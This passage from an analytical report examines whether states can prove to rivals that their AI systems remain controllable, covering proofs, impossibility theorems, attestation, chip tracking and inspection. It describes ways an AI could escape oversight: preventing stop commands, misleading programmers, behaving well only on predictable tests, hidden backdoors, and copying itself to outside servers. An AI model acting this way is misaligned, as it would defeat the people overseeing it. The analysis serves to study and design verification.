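A proof is better than a score because a proof about *every* stop command covers both drills and emergencies. But it doesn't remove any incentive the AI has to keep running. If the AI does better when it keeps running, and engineers have proved that it must obey stop commands, its remaining option is to make sure that nobody sends one. Soares and colleagues make the same point about penalties for deception. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to do so that the formal definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

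### When a whole society loses control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles one by one, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People also have less power to insist on it, because their wages, strikes and votes have less influence. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and any firm or country that holds back puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

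Every AI system in such a society could satisfy all the statements above, and people would still lose the practical choice of stopping them all. Each system could stop within a second of its owner's command, and each owner could have a reliable way to force it off. But an owner who switched off an AI would lose business to competitors who kept theirs running, and a government that switched them all off might stop the food supply.

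Proofs about AI systems leave a conceptual gap, because they describe machines, while the danger concerns society as a whole. Proving that each of a million systems obeys its owner doesn't show how much influence ordinary people have left. A model of the whole society could in principle express the claim that humans remain in control, but it would have to predict politics and markets for decades.

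It isn't clear how much a rival government would care if its neighbour's institutions declined. It might welcome the decline or consider it none of its business. But it would have reason to worry if decisions about war came to depend on systems that nobody in the other country was still willing to overrule. A control claim that covers only whether individual machines can be stopped would not address that worry.

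### Whose control?

The Safety Report's definition concerns systems outside *anyone's* control, so a weapon that perfectly obeys a hostile general counts as under control, as does a surveillance system that obeys a dictator. A proof of perfect obedience might alarm a neighboring state, because it would show that the other side's AI will carry out an order to attack.

Carey and Everitt define an agent as controllable only relative to a particular person. In the notation of the toy model, a declaring state might prove ⟨⟨our government⟩⟩ F off. The inspecting state might prefer ⟨⟨either government⟩⟩ F off, but no state would give a rival an off switch for its most important systems.

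An episode from June 2026 shows how these interests can diverge even without hostility. Perez recounts that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored full access at the start of July. The withdrawal worked and the models were under human control throughout, but users in other countries had no say in the decision.

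A stop command must also work only for the right person. In another case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The owner lost control of the agent because it was so obedient. A state that made its systems very easy to stop would also make them easy to sabotage, so it might have good security reasons not to tell a rival how the stop command works.

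Two rival states can still share an interest in the narrower claim that an AI system obeys its owner. Neither gains from a system that obeys nobody, and neither can deter such a system the way it can deter another government. But a proof of this claim addresses only the fear of runaway AI, not the rivals' fear of each other, which existed before AI.

### What partial specifications are good for

A property can be worth proving even if it falls short of a full definition of control. In 1893, as Perez mentions, the US Congress required railways that crossed state lines to fit continuous brakes, so that the driver could control the train's speed. Congress did not need to define a safe railway to do this. The brakes didn't help if the driver was asleep or the signal was wrong, but they removed one common way for a train to get out of control.

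Proofs about stopping could do something similar for AI. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped the harm but didn't, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to intervene for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means for physical machines and AI agents. A proved stop mechanism would supply those technical means.

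Partial specifications also work better together. The deadline doesn't cover copies of the system on other computers, but a proof that the system cannot open an outside connection rules out the simplest way of making one. The forcing strategy fails if people don't know which switch works, but a status display proven to be always correct would show them. Chemical plants also use layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown follows if that fails, and relief valves and physical containment are the backup if both fail. Each added proof rules out a specific way of losing control, and an inspecting state can check it without first agreeing on what control means.

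## Do impossibility theorems rule out a proof of control?

Several papers argue that even if two rival states agreed on a specification, it would be logically impossible for one to prove to the other that its AI meets it. These arguments usually start from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to write a program that takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write such a program.

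Suppose somebody wrote a program H that could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a short program D that takes the text of a program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* stops when given its own text. D loops for ever if H reports that *p* stops, and stops if H reports that *p* runs for ever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H reports about it, so H is wrong about at least one program.

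### Rice's theorem

Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so that two programs with identical behaviour either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is:

for any non-trivial behavioural property, no program can take every possible program as input and always determine correctly whether it has the property.

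Rice (1953) states this result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive", where "recursive" means decidable by a program.

The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Take the property "never outputs the command OPEN", and suppose that a checker could decide it for every program. To find out whether program A stops on input *i*, write a new program T that does two things, whatever its own input:

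1. run A on *i* and ignore the result;
2. output OPEN.

If A stops, T outputs OPEN. If A runs for ever, T never reaches the second step, so it never outputs OPEN. The checker could therefore determine from T whether A stops, which no program can do for every A and *i*. The same proof works for any other non-trivial behavioural property if step 2 is changed. A program that runs for ever without output either has the property or lacks it, and step 2 then imitates a program for which the opposite is true.

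A perfect checker would also have to settle hard mathematical questions. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, where *n* is more than 2, and output OPEN if it finds any. It will never output OPEN, because of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, the Fermat program is safe, and a state could now hand over a certificate of its safety, based on the computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 2026.

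A sound method never certifies a false statement, and a *complete* method certifies every true one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Rice's theorem implies that no checker for a behavioural property of all programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Engineers usually keep soundness and give up completeness by letting the checker answer "unknown". Interval arithmetic is incomplete in this way, which is why it failed to prove a true bound in the earlier example of a small neural network.

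An inspecting state can also make rules about how a program is written rather than how it behaves. For example, it could require every loop to have a limit fixed in advance, which guarantees that the loops end. A checker can confirm that the limits are there by reading the program's text once. The rule would exclude many harmless programs, and programmers would have to rewrite them.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real computer, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. This is little help in practice, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. The obstacle for any real machine is therefore size, which is a technical gap.

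A treaty would cover particular systems for a limited period and could allow the checker to reject some compliant systems, so Rice's theorem is no objection to it. The theorem does suggest that some compliant systems will fail to get a certificate, and that the declaring state will have to redesign them or go without.

### Can a safe and trusted AI match people?

Three recent papers appear to go further. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time, under definitions much narrower than those words suggest.

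- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses Turing's trick again. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A answers "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. If A answered "always stops", the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G therefore stops. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G stops. A cannot give the same answer, so it fails to solve a problem that people can solve.

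The people succeed only because they are allowed to assume that A makes no false claims. A could just as easily work out that G stops *if* A makes no false claims, but it cannot give a conditional answer in this set-up.

The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with control. Its definition of safety would include a system that gives a terrorist an accurate recipe for nerve gas but exclude one that sometimes makes arithmetic errors. A treaty also wouldn't require a controlled AI to match people on every puzzle.

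Panigrahy and Sharan revised their paper for the FORC 2026 conference as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. The revised version replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the mathematics better. Trust is now relative to a particular set of people, so one state can trust a system that another doesn't.

The revised version also has a result that matters more to inspectors, about AI systems that judge whether a program ever enters one of a list of "harmful" states. An inspector might well want an AI to do this. If such a system is accurate and trusted, there will be some program that people can prove harmless but the system cannot.

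Asking only about a limited period doesn't avoid the problem. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people can easily prove will not stop within *T* steps. An accurate system must answer "don't know" about this program unless the system itself runs for almost *T* steps. Training the system to handle that program doesn't help, because the improved system has the same limitation with a different program.

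Each of these programs causes difficulty because it runs the AI inspector on its own code. An inspecting state could refuse to certify programs that do this and would lose very little. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results describe the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### Can a changing system pass every inspection?

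Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves a theorem about verifying systems that modify themselves. A verification scheme is *bounded* if at each stage it checks the system's behavior on a finite list of inputs. It is *faithful* if it certifies every system that behaves correctly on the whole list. For every bounded, faithful scheme, there is an evolving system that passes at every stage while violating the safety property at every stage.

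The proof uses a system that, at each stage, behaves correctly on the listed inputs and badly on all the others. There are always others, because the list is finite and the number of possible inputs is infinite.

This is a good argument against relying on tests that the other side can predict. If inspectors always use the same 10,000 prompts, a dishonest state can build a system that behaves well on those. Surprise tests would help, because the system in the proof would fail as soon as inspectors tried anything off the list, but a system that misbehaved on one input in a billion would probably still pass them.

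But the theorem doesn't cover proofs. A bounded scheme uses only a finite number of outputs, not the code or a certificate. In the earlier example, a proof with four cases covered all of the small network's infinitely many possible inputs.

The theorem doesn't cover cautious checkers either, because a checker that answers "unknown" after a perfect set of test results is not faithful. Gumbau Mezquita dismisses such checkers because they either certify nothing or reject some safe systems, but a treaty could tolerate a checker that rejects some safe systems.

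The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next change to itself will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving that status. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can make this prediction even for a system already known to be safe, and therefore that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

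That conclusion doesn't follow. In the paper's example, the "safe" programs are those that answer every input, and the update turns any program into one that answers at most one input. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can therefore predict that the next version won't be, but it is difficult to find out whether the current version is safe.

The paper also argues that only another AGI could adequately supervise an AGI, and that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Certificates avoid this regress because a small proof checker can check a proof about a system far more capable than itself. Gumbau Mezquita lists proofs attached to actions among the possible ways to contain an AI, but notes that the AI cannot take a safe action if the proof would be too complex.

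### Is some good behaviour too complex to certify?

The third paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

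Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes each use of an AI system as a string *x*, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output has to follow. The theorem is that a sound formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules that never proves anything false, cannot prove any statement of the following form once *n* is large enough:

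*x* complies with its policy, and the complexity of *x* is more than *n*.

Suppose it could. A programmer could then write a program that searches all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then prints *x*. The program consists of a fixed part plus the digits of *n*, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. But the proof it found shows that no program that short can print *x*, which is a contradiction.

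The second half of the statement, about complexity, causes all the difficulty. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string is more complex than a certain limit. It therefore also cannot prove that a particular string both complies with a policy and exceeds that limit.

The theorem doesn't support Hasan's further conclusion that no fixed formal system can certify all compliant behaviour above a given complexity. As a counterexample, suppose the policy requires an output of at most 10. The input is a photograph of random static, which has enormous complexity, and the output is 7. To prove compliance, a formal system only has to prove that 7 is at most 10. It can do the same for every compliant output, however complex the photograph.

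Hasan's practical proposal is better than the argument for it. The AI system would attach a proof to each output for a checker to verify, so no single procedure would have to recognise all good behaviour. This could suit a treaty, because the declaring state would need proofs only for what its system did. The proofs would still require a specification and, for most actions, a world model.

### Designing systems for proof

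Omohundro argues that the halting problem doesn't rule out safety proofs, because engineers don't need to verify software in general and can design their own systems to be provably safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, outline how this might work for advanced AI. AI would first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then turn them into ordinary code with a proof of compliance. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. They also use logic to argue for proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI might find it. Every true safety property of a finite machine does have a proof, but the shortest one might be too long for anyone to write down.

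Omohundro's reply deals with Rice's theorem, which applies only to procedures that must handle every program. Its weakness is that nobody designed today's frontier models so that their properties could be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the powerful systems they have in mind "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy for such proofs.

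They don't expect this to make AI less capable. They think neural networks are special because they can learn, but that ordinary code can run a good algorithm just as well once a network has learned it. An AI might write out its own knowledge as code, or a second AI might extract the code from the first one's parameters. They worry that the first method might need an AI already as capable as a person, by which time it could be too late. Neither method yet works for a general-purpose chatbot.

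For now, Omohundro's reply works best for the equipment around a model, such as a gatekeeper, a stop circuit or the software that isolates the model from the internet, because engineers can build all of these from scratch with a proof in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that an AI nobody understands could supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Hasan proposed something similar three years later.

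### What matters when the system keeps changing

Each update can require a new proof, so an automatic gate that approves good updates and blocks bad ones would be convenient.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can be perfect. If the gate always reaches a decision, it will either accept an update that isn't a real improvement or reject one that is. The update that defeats the gate runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Keeping the gate secret makes such an update harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

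A time limit defeats this trick. If the gate runs each candidate update for a fixed number of steps and checks only what happens in those steps, an update that tries to run the whole gate inside itself will not finish within the limit. Moser and colleagues show that the gate can then be right about every candidate it examines, but only about what the candidate does within the time limit.

That can go badly wrong over many updates. In their example, each update makes the system faster at one task but makes it fail another that it used to complete slowly. With 20 tasks, the results are:

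| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After 10 updates | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The gate registers an improvement every time, while the number of tasks the system can solve falls from 20 to 10. This can happen without anyone cheating. Occasional longer tests would reveal the loss.

This result matters for a treaty even though it concerns performance rather than safety. If inspectors compare each version only with the one before, the system can get steadily worse in ways they don't measure. Certifying that every version meets the same specification prevents such a decline, but only in what the specification covers.

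Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares gates that use proofs with gates that classify updates by their measurable features. When safe and unsafe updates can look alike, a classifier has to become very strict to keep the total risk low. In one example, the gate may accept at most one in a million unsafe updates. The best possible classifier would then accept only about 87 of every million safe updates, while a sound, proof-based gate that recognised half of the safe updates would accept 500,000 and no unsafe ones.

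The proof-based gate starts from a version known to be safe with some margin. If engineers can prove a limit on how much a small change in the parameters affects the system's behaviour, every small enough update is safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters, and the gate accepted about 35% of the safe updates. But the guarantee at that size relied on an estimated limit, and the fully proved guarantee covered at most 17,408 parameters. The 35% figure also ignores how useful each update is, and a version that stays close to the original may not be much better.

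These two papers matter more for frequently updated systems than the three broader impossibility results do. Gumbau Mezquita's paper usefully points out that if a new version starts work before the checker has finished with it, nobody knows during that time whether it is safe. A treaty could require each new version to wait for its certificate. Waiting would be a burden for a state that updates its systems every week, especially if a sound checker also rejects many good updates, and the state would be tempted to skip the check in a crisis.

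Both sides could avoid much of this burden by proving properties of the parts that don't change. The earlier proof for the power line assumes nothing about the AI agent that chooses the orders, so it covers every later version of the agent, including versions the agent writes. The proof stops applying if an update can alter the gatekeeper.

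## What does a rival still not know after checking a valid proof?

Suppose the declaring state provides a proof that an AI system, including the gatekeeper around it, never sends a command on an agreed forbidden list. The inspecting state runs its own proof checker and finds every step valid. It now knows that the property holds for the mathematical description of the system used in the proof, but it doesn't yet know whether any machine in the other country matches that description.

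Three reports on how states could check each other's AI cover most of the remaining questions, although proofs play only a small part in the reports. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the AI in question and want to keep their work secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is in effect about how the United States and China could each tell whether the other was keeping a bilateral agreement.

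### Is the proved model the one that is running?

A certificate about a network refers to its exact parameters. The simplest way to check that a running system matches the certificate would be to compare the system's parameter file with the certified one, but the declaring state won't hand over such valuable files.

A hash function solves part of this problem. It is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string, in a way nobody knows how to reverse. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing one digit in a trillion-parameter model gives a completely different string. A state that publishes the string *commits* to the file. Other states learn nothing useful about the file's contents, but if the state later shows them a different file, the strings won't match.

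To cheat, the declaring state would need two models with the same string, so that it could show the harmless one and run the other. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years.

A commitment identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file is running. The chip has to report that itself, through a process called remote attestation. A simple version has five steps.

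1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. The chip computes the hash of the software and the model that it has loaded.
3. The inspecting state sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip uses its secret key to sign the hash and the number together.
5. The inspecting state checks the signature with the public key, then compares the hash with that of the model in the certificate.

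The operator can't reuse an old answer because the number is new each time. But Harack and colleagues stress that the method depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip can run one model and sign the hash of another.

Recent Nvidia chips offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the people who operate the chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic tools for checking AI models this way to arrive soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack similarly judged that confidential computing was probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because nobody had designed it to resist a great power. Harack also described a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic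 ran jointly inspected code on data that they kept private from one another. The demonstration shows that such an exchange can work between partners, but making it work against an opponent who wants to cheat is much harder.

The inspecting state's proof checker also has to read the network's parameters to confirm the proof. This could happen in a data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues propose, which both states would jointly build and guard on neutral ground. The declaring state would send its model there in encrypted form. Software that both states had approved would confirm that the model's hash matched the one from the declaring state's own data centre, run the agreed tests, release only the results and delete the model. A proof checker could be one of the tests.

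No such system exists yet. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet check whether they were following rules about the computing in each other's data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Zero-knowledge proofs, which already work for GPT-2, might eventually let a state prove that its secret model has a valid certificate without sending the model anywhere.

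### Has anything changed since the proof?

Any change to a model changes its hash, so an inspecting state that keeps asking for attestations will notice an update. It won't learn how much the model has changed, because a small correction and a complete replacement both produce an unrelated hash. Harack and colleagues treat recognizing near-identical models as a separate problem that requires a kind of fingerprint the owner cannot manipulate. Without one, inspectors have to treat every update as a new model.

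Operators can also change what a system does without altering the model. If they give it web access, a bank account, a longer memory or new standing instructions, the hash of the parameters stays the same. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover the model, the code around it, its instructions and its list of permitted tools.

Even that is not enough for a system that uses the internet. Harack and colleagues warn that outside tools raise "potentially unresolvable problems" for their scheme, because the system can send data out and bring data in. For example, an agent could rent a server abroad and run a different model there to do part of its work. The attestation from the home data centre would still be accurate, but it would cover only part of the agent's work. This limitation is serious because agents with internet access are the kind most likely to escape control, and many of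 the most useful agents have such access. A proved gatekeeper could restrict which connections the agent opens, but nobody can prove what the computer at the other end will do.

A rival also doesn't know what happens between checks. An operator could run the declared model for the inspection and swap it afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest asking each chip for a signed reply every few seconds, which would leave little time to tamper with it. But AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is weak evidence of cheating. If each chip failed once in three years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 90 a day, and inspectors would have to find out which had really failed.

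### Are there systems that nobody declared?

The inspecting state also has to believe that the declaring state has no other system of this kind. Harack and colleagues explain why negative claims like this carry a heavier burden of proof than positive ones. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it has to account for everywhere the capability might be, and a single hidden laboratory would make the claim false.

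The certificate also contains a negative claim, that no input leads to a forbidden command. Mathematicians often prove claims like this, and they can do so here because the set of possible inputs is exactly defined, so one argument can cover them all. But nobody has an exact list of the computers in a country, so inspectors have to search, and each empty building makes them only slightly more confident about the rest.

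According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors cope with this problem in three ways. They ask for declarations, because they can check a statement about a particular site. They look for omissions using other sources, such as satellite images and intelligence reports. And they count a scarce resource that a hidden project would need, most obviously chips in the case of AI, since every unit they find in permitted use leaves one fewer for anything else.

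Scher and Thiergart call one version of this compute accounting. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. The operator logs every job, and inspectors re-run a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues would also use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did. If the inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 equal the most that 500 chips could do in a month.

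How worrying that is depends on what the inspectors fear. Five hundred chips are far too few for the large projects that Baker and colleagues want to detect. But a finished model needs much less computing to run than it took to train. Nvidia sells a machine with 72 AI chips, so 500 chips would fill almost seven of them. A method that reliably catches a secret training project could therefore miss a copy of a model that has escaped its owner's control.

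Hidden sites are harder to rule out than hidden work at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one project across many small sites. Tracking is easier because few companies make advanced chips or the machines they require. Harack and colleagues noted in 2025 that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the chips. Both states could keep a register of chips. Inspectors could identify each chip without advanced technology by putting glitter glue on it and photographing the pattern, which would be very hard to copy.

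Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if states let them in. But the world already has millions of AI chips, and smugglers have had years to move some of them. A register that covered 99% of ten million chips would miss 100,000. A site with 100,000 chips would use more than 100 megawatts, which should be visible in electricity records, but a site with 1,000 would use only a megawatt or two, and its owner could probably hide it inside an ordinary factory.

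People may be a better source of information about small sites than electricity meters. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work among their methods, and note that these need less preparation than new hardware. They say nobody knows how well such methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state could staff a secret project entirely with people it trusts. If a spy reveals a hidden site, the inspecting state may be unable to accuse anyone without exposing the spy.

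A government's declaration can also be honest but incomplete. It lists only the systems the government knows about, and a company may have hidden a project or an AI system may have copied itself elsewhere undetected. Such honest errors matter more for a claim of AI control than in most arms control, because a missile can't secretly leave its base on its own.

### Who chose the statement to prove?

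A state that knows its system's weaknesses can choose a specification that leaves them out. If a model sometimes interferes with water supplies, the declaring state can give a valid proof that the model never sends commands to a power station, but that proof doesn't cover water supplies.

A system can also meet a specification trivially. Suppose the certificate proves that the system stops within one second of every authorised command. If the definition of "authorised" requires a digital key that nobody has, there are no authorised commands, so the claim is true however the system behaves, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

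The only reliable defence is for the inspecting state's experts to read the specification closely. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that computer-checked proofs in that field often need the same attention from human experts. Baker and colleagues raise the broader issue that even if inspectors can confirm that a model obeys a technical rule, somebody still has to work out whether the rule achieves what the two governments wanted. Their report leaves that work to others, as do most proposals for checking agreements.

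Inspectors can keep their tests secret, as Harack suggests, so that the declaring state cannot train its systems to pass them. Specifications are harder to keep secret, because the declaring state needs to see a specification before it can prove that its model meets it. The declaring state could partly solve this problem by publishing a hash of its model before the inspecting state chooses a specification. It would then have to prove that this same model meets the specification, so it could not retrain the model to fit. A failure to prove this would not show that the model was unsafe, but the inspecting state would know where to ask more questions.

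Secret tests would help find what the specification left out, but they also have limits. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model's maker can plant a flaw that no practical amount of testing will find. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluating AI is still at an early stage. States may therefore be unable to check many important properties even when they have the right model and secure hardware. Better access would do little to help, because the gap is mostly conceptual.

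### Can both sides trust the checking hardware?

Attestation moves the inspecting state's trust from the operator to the chip, so it matters who made the chip. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Taking some chips apart would not rule out a flaw that the manufacturer could have hidden in the others, because nobody can prove that two such chips are identical.

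Inspectors could instead watch the chips being made. But the leading designers and manufacturers depend on trade secrets, and their governments would probably object.

Simpler chips avoid the problem. Engineers can already photograph every part of an older chip that has a single layer and larger components. Such chips are much too slow for a frontier AI model, but they could run a small proof checker if the certificates were not enormously long. Each state could also build its own machine to check proofs. Hardware is therefore a much smaller obstacle to checking a proof than to confirming which model is running, because the second task involves the AI chips themselves.

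Inspectors could get around this problem by monitoring the cables between the AI chips without examining the chips themselves. A simple device on each cable would record the traffic and send the inspecting state a hash of every message. Later, in the neutral data centre, inspectors could ask to see a few messages and use the hashes to check whether the declaring state had altered them. If neither side trusted the other's device, each could attach its own, and any difference between the two sets of hashes would raise an alarm.

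Checking a small random sample of messages can catch common violations but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose inspectors choose 300 messages at random out of a million. If 1% of the messages break the rules, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one message breaks the rules, the chance is 0.03%. A secret training project would produce many suspicious messages, but an AI system might need only one to copy its password to an outside server. Software that examined every message would do better, if the inspectors could describe in advance what it should look for.

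Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build such devices in as little as several months of focused work, though they list many open questions about cost and large-scale use. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that states could get around both the features built into chips and the devices attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology, though it would expose some secrets.

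Baker and colleagues hope to reduce the risk by combining six methods: features inside the chips, devices on the network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three methods each missed a violation 30% of the time, and did so independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But misses are not always independent, because a hidden site with no registered chips evades every device at the declared sites.

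### What if the cryptography fails?

Commitments and attestation both depend on mathematical problems that people believe are hard to solve. A commitment fails if somebody can find two files with the same hash, and an attestation fails if somebody can forge the chip's signature. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cryptography behind the internet was "profoundly reliable", and few people would have disagreed at the time.

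On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of that cryptography. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms or mention hashes, commitments or attestation.

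Outside experts have had to guess. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had issued an advisory urging operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the advisory implied because its recommendations largely repeated earlier guidance, and concluded that the public wording doesn't show which reading is right.

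If Valsorda is right, attestation is in more danger than commitments. A state that knew the attack could work out a chip's secret key from its public key, without opening the chip, and then sign whatever it liked. Chips with better signatures would solve the problem, but states might have to wait for them, because a key built into hardware may be impossible to replace. Commitments look safer because the post-quantum standards use common hash functions, so a serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected the standards too. This is an inference from what the two companies said, and they gave no direct assurance.

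How these weaknesses were found may matter more to rival states than the details. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers used one of its models to attack HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. But a state with powerful AI could find a weakness, keep it secret, and use it to forge evidence that its rival considered unforgeable. Harack and colleagues suggest committing to each file with several hash functions at once, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. An agreement would also need a quick way to replace any algorithm that failed.

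### How much should a certificate change a rival's mind?

The inspecting state will probably never answer all these questions with certainty, but it can estimate how much the certificate should affect its beliefs. Suppose it starts with a 0.7 probability that its rival's AI is under control. If the AI is under control, a valid certificate appears with probability 0.9, since proof tools sometimes fail. Let *q* be the probability that a valid certificate would appear even if control were lacking. By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing the certificate is

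0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × *q*).

The belief rises only to 0.78 if *q* is 0.6 but to 0.98 if *q* is 0.05, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

What decides *q* is how many of the possible failures the certificate covers. A sound certificate cannot appear if the failure is one that it rules out. If the failure lies elsewhere, for example in an undeclared system, the certificate is as likely to appear as it would be if all were well. So *q* is 0.9 × *s*, where *s* is the share of possible failures, weighted by how likely they are, that the certificate doesn't cover. The 0.9 then cancels out, which leaves

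0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*s*).

| Share of failures not covered (*s*) | *q* | Belief after a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Two thirds | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| One third | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| One eighteenth | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The result also depends on the rival's starting belief. A more suspicious rival that began at 0.3 would reach 0.39 if the proof did not cover two thirds of the failures, and 0.89 if it did not cover one eighteenth. How high the figure must be before a government acts on it is a political question.

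The formula also assumes that a state with a hidden problem is no more eager to offer certificates than an honest one. If it were more eager, and *q* were 0.95, a valid certificate would lower the rival's belief from 0.70 to 0.69.

The same arithmetic can show where further effort would help most. Suppose the inspecting state thinks that, out of every twelve ways its rival could lack control, four involve an undeclared system, two involve a swapped or updated model, two involve behaviour that the specification leaves out, and the certificate rules out the other four. That leaves eight of the twelve uncovered, so its belief that the rival has control is 0.78. A faster proof tool that found the same certificate would not change this figure. Reliable attestation would rule out swapped or updated models and raise the belief to 0.82. Also ruling out undeclared systems would raise it to 0.93.

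## Have states accepted narrow evidence for a broad assurance before?

Governments have often had to decide, mostly in arms control, how much uncertainty about a rival to accept. The closest precedent for a claim that an AI is under control is the nuclear inspection system, in which a state promises never to build nuclear weapons and inspectors check something much narrower.

### Counting plutonium

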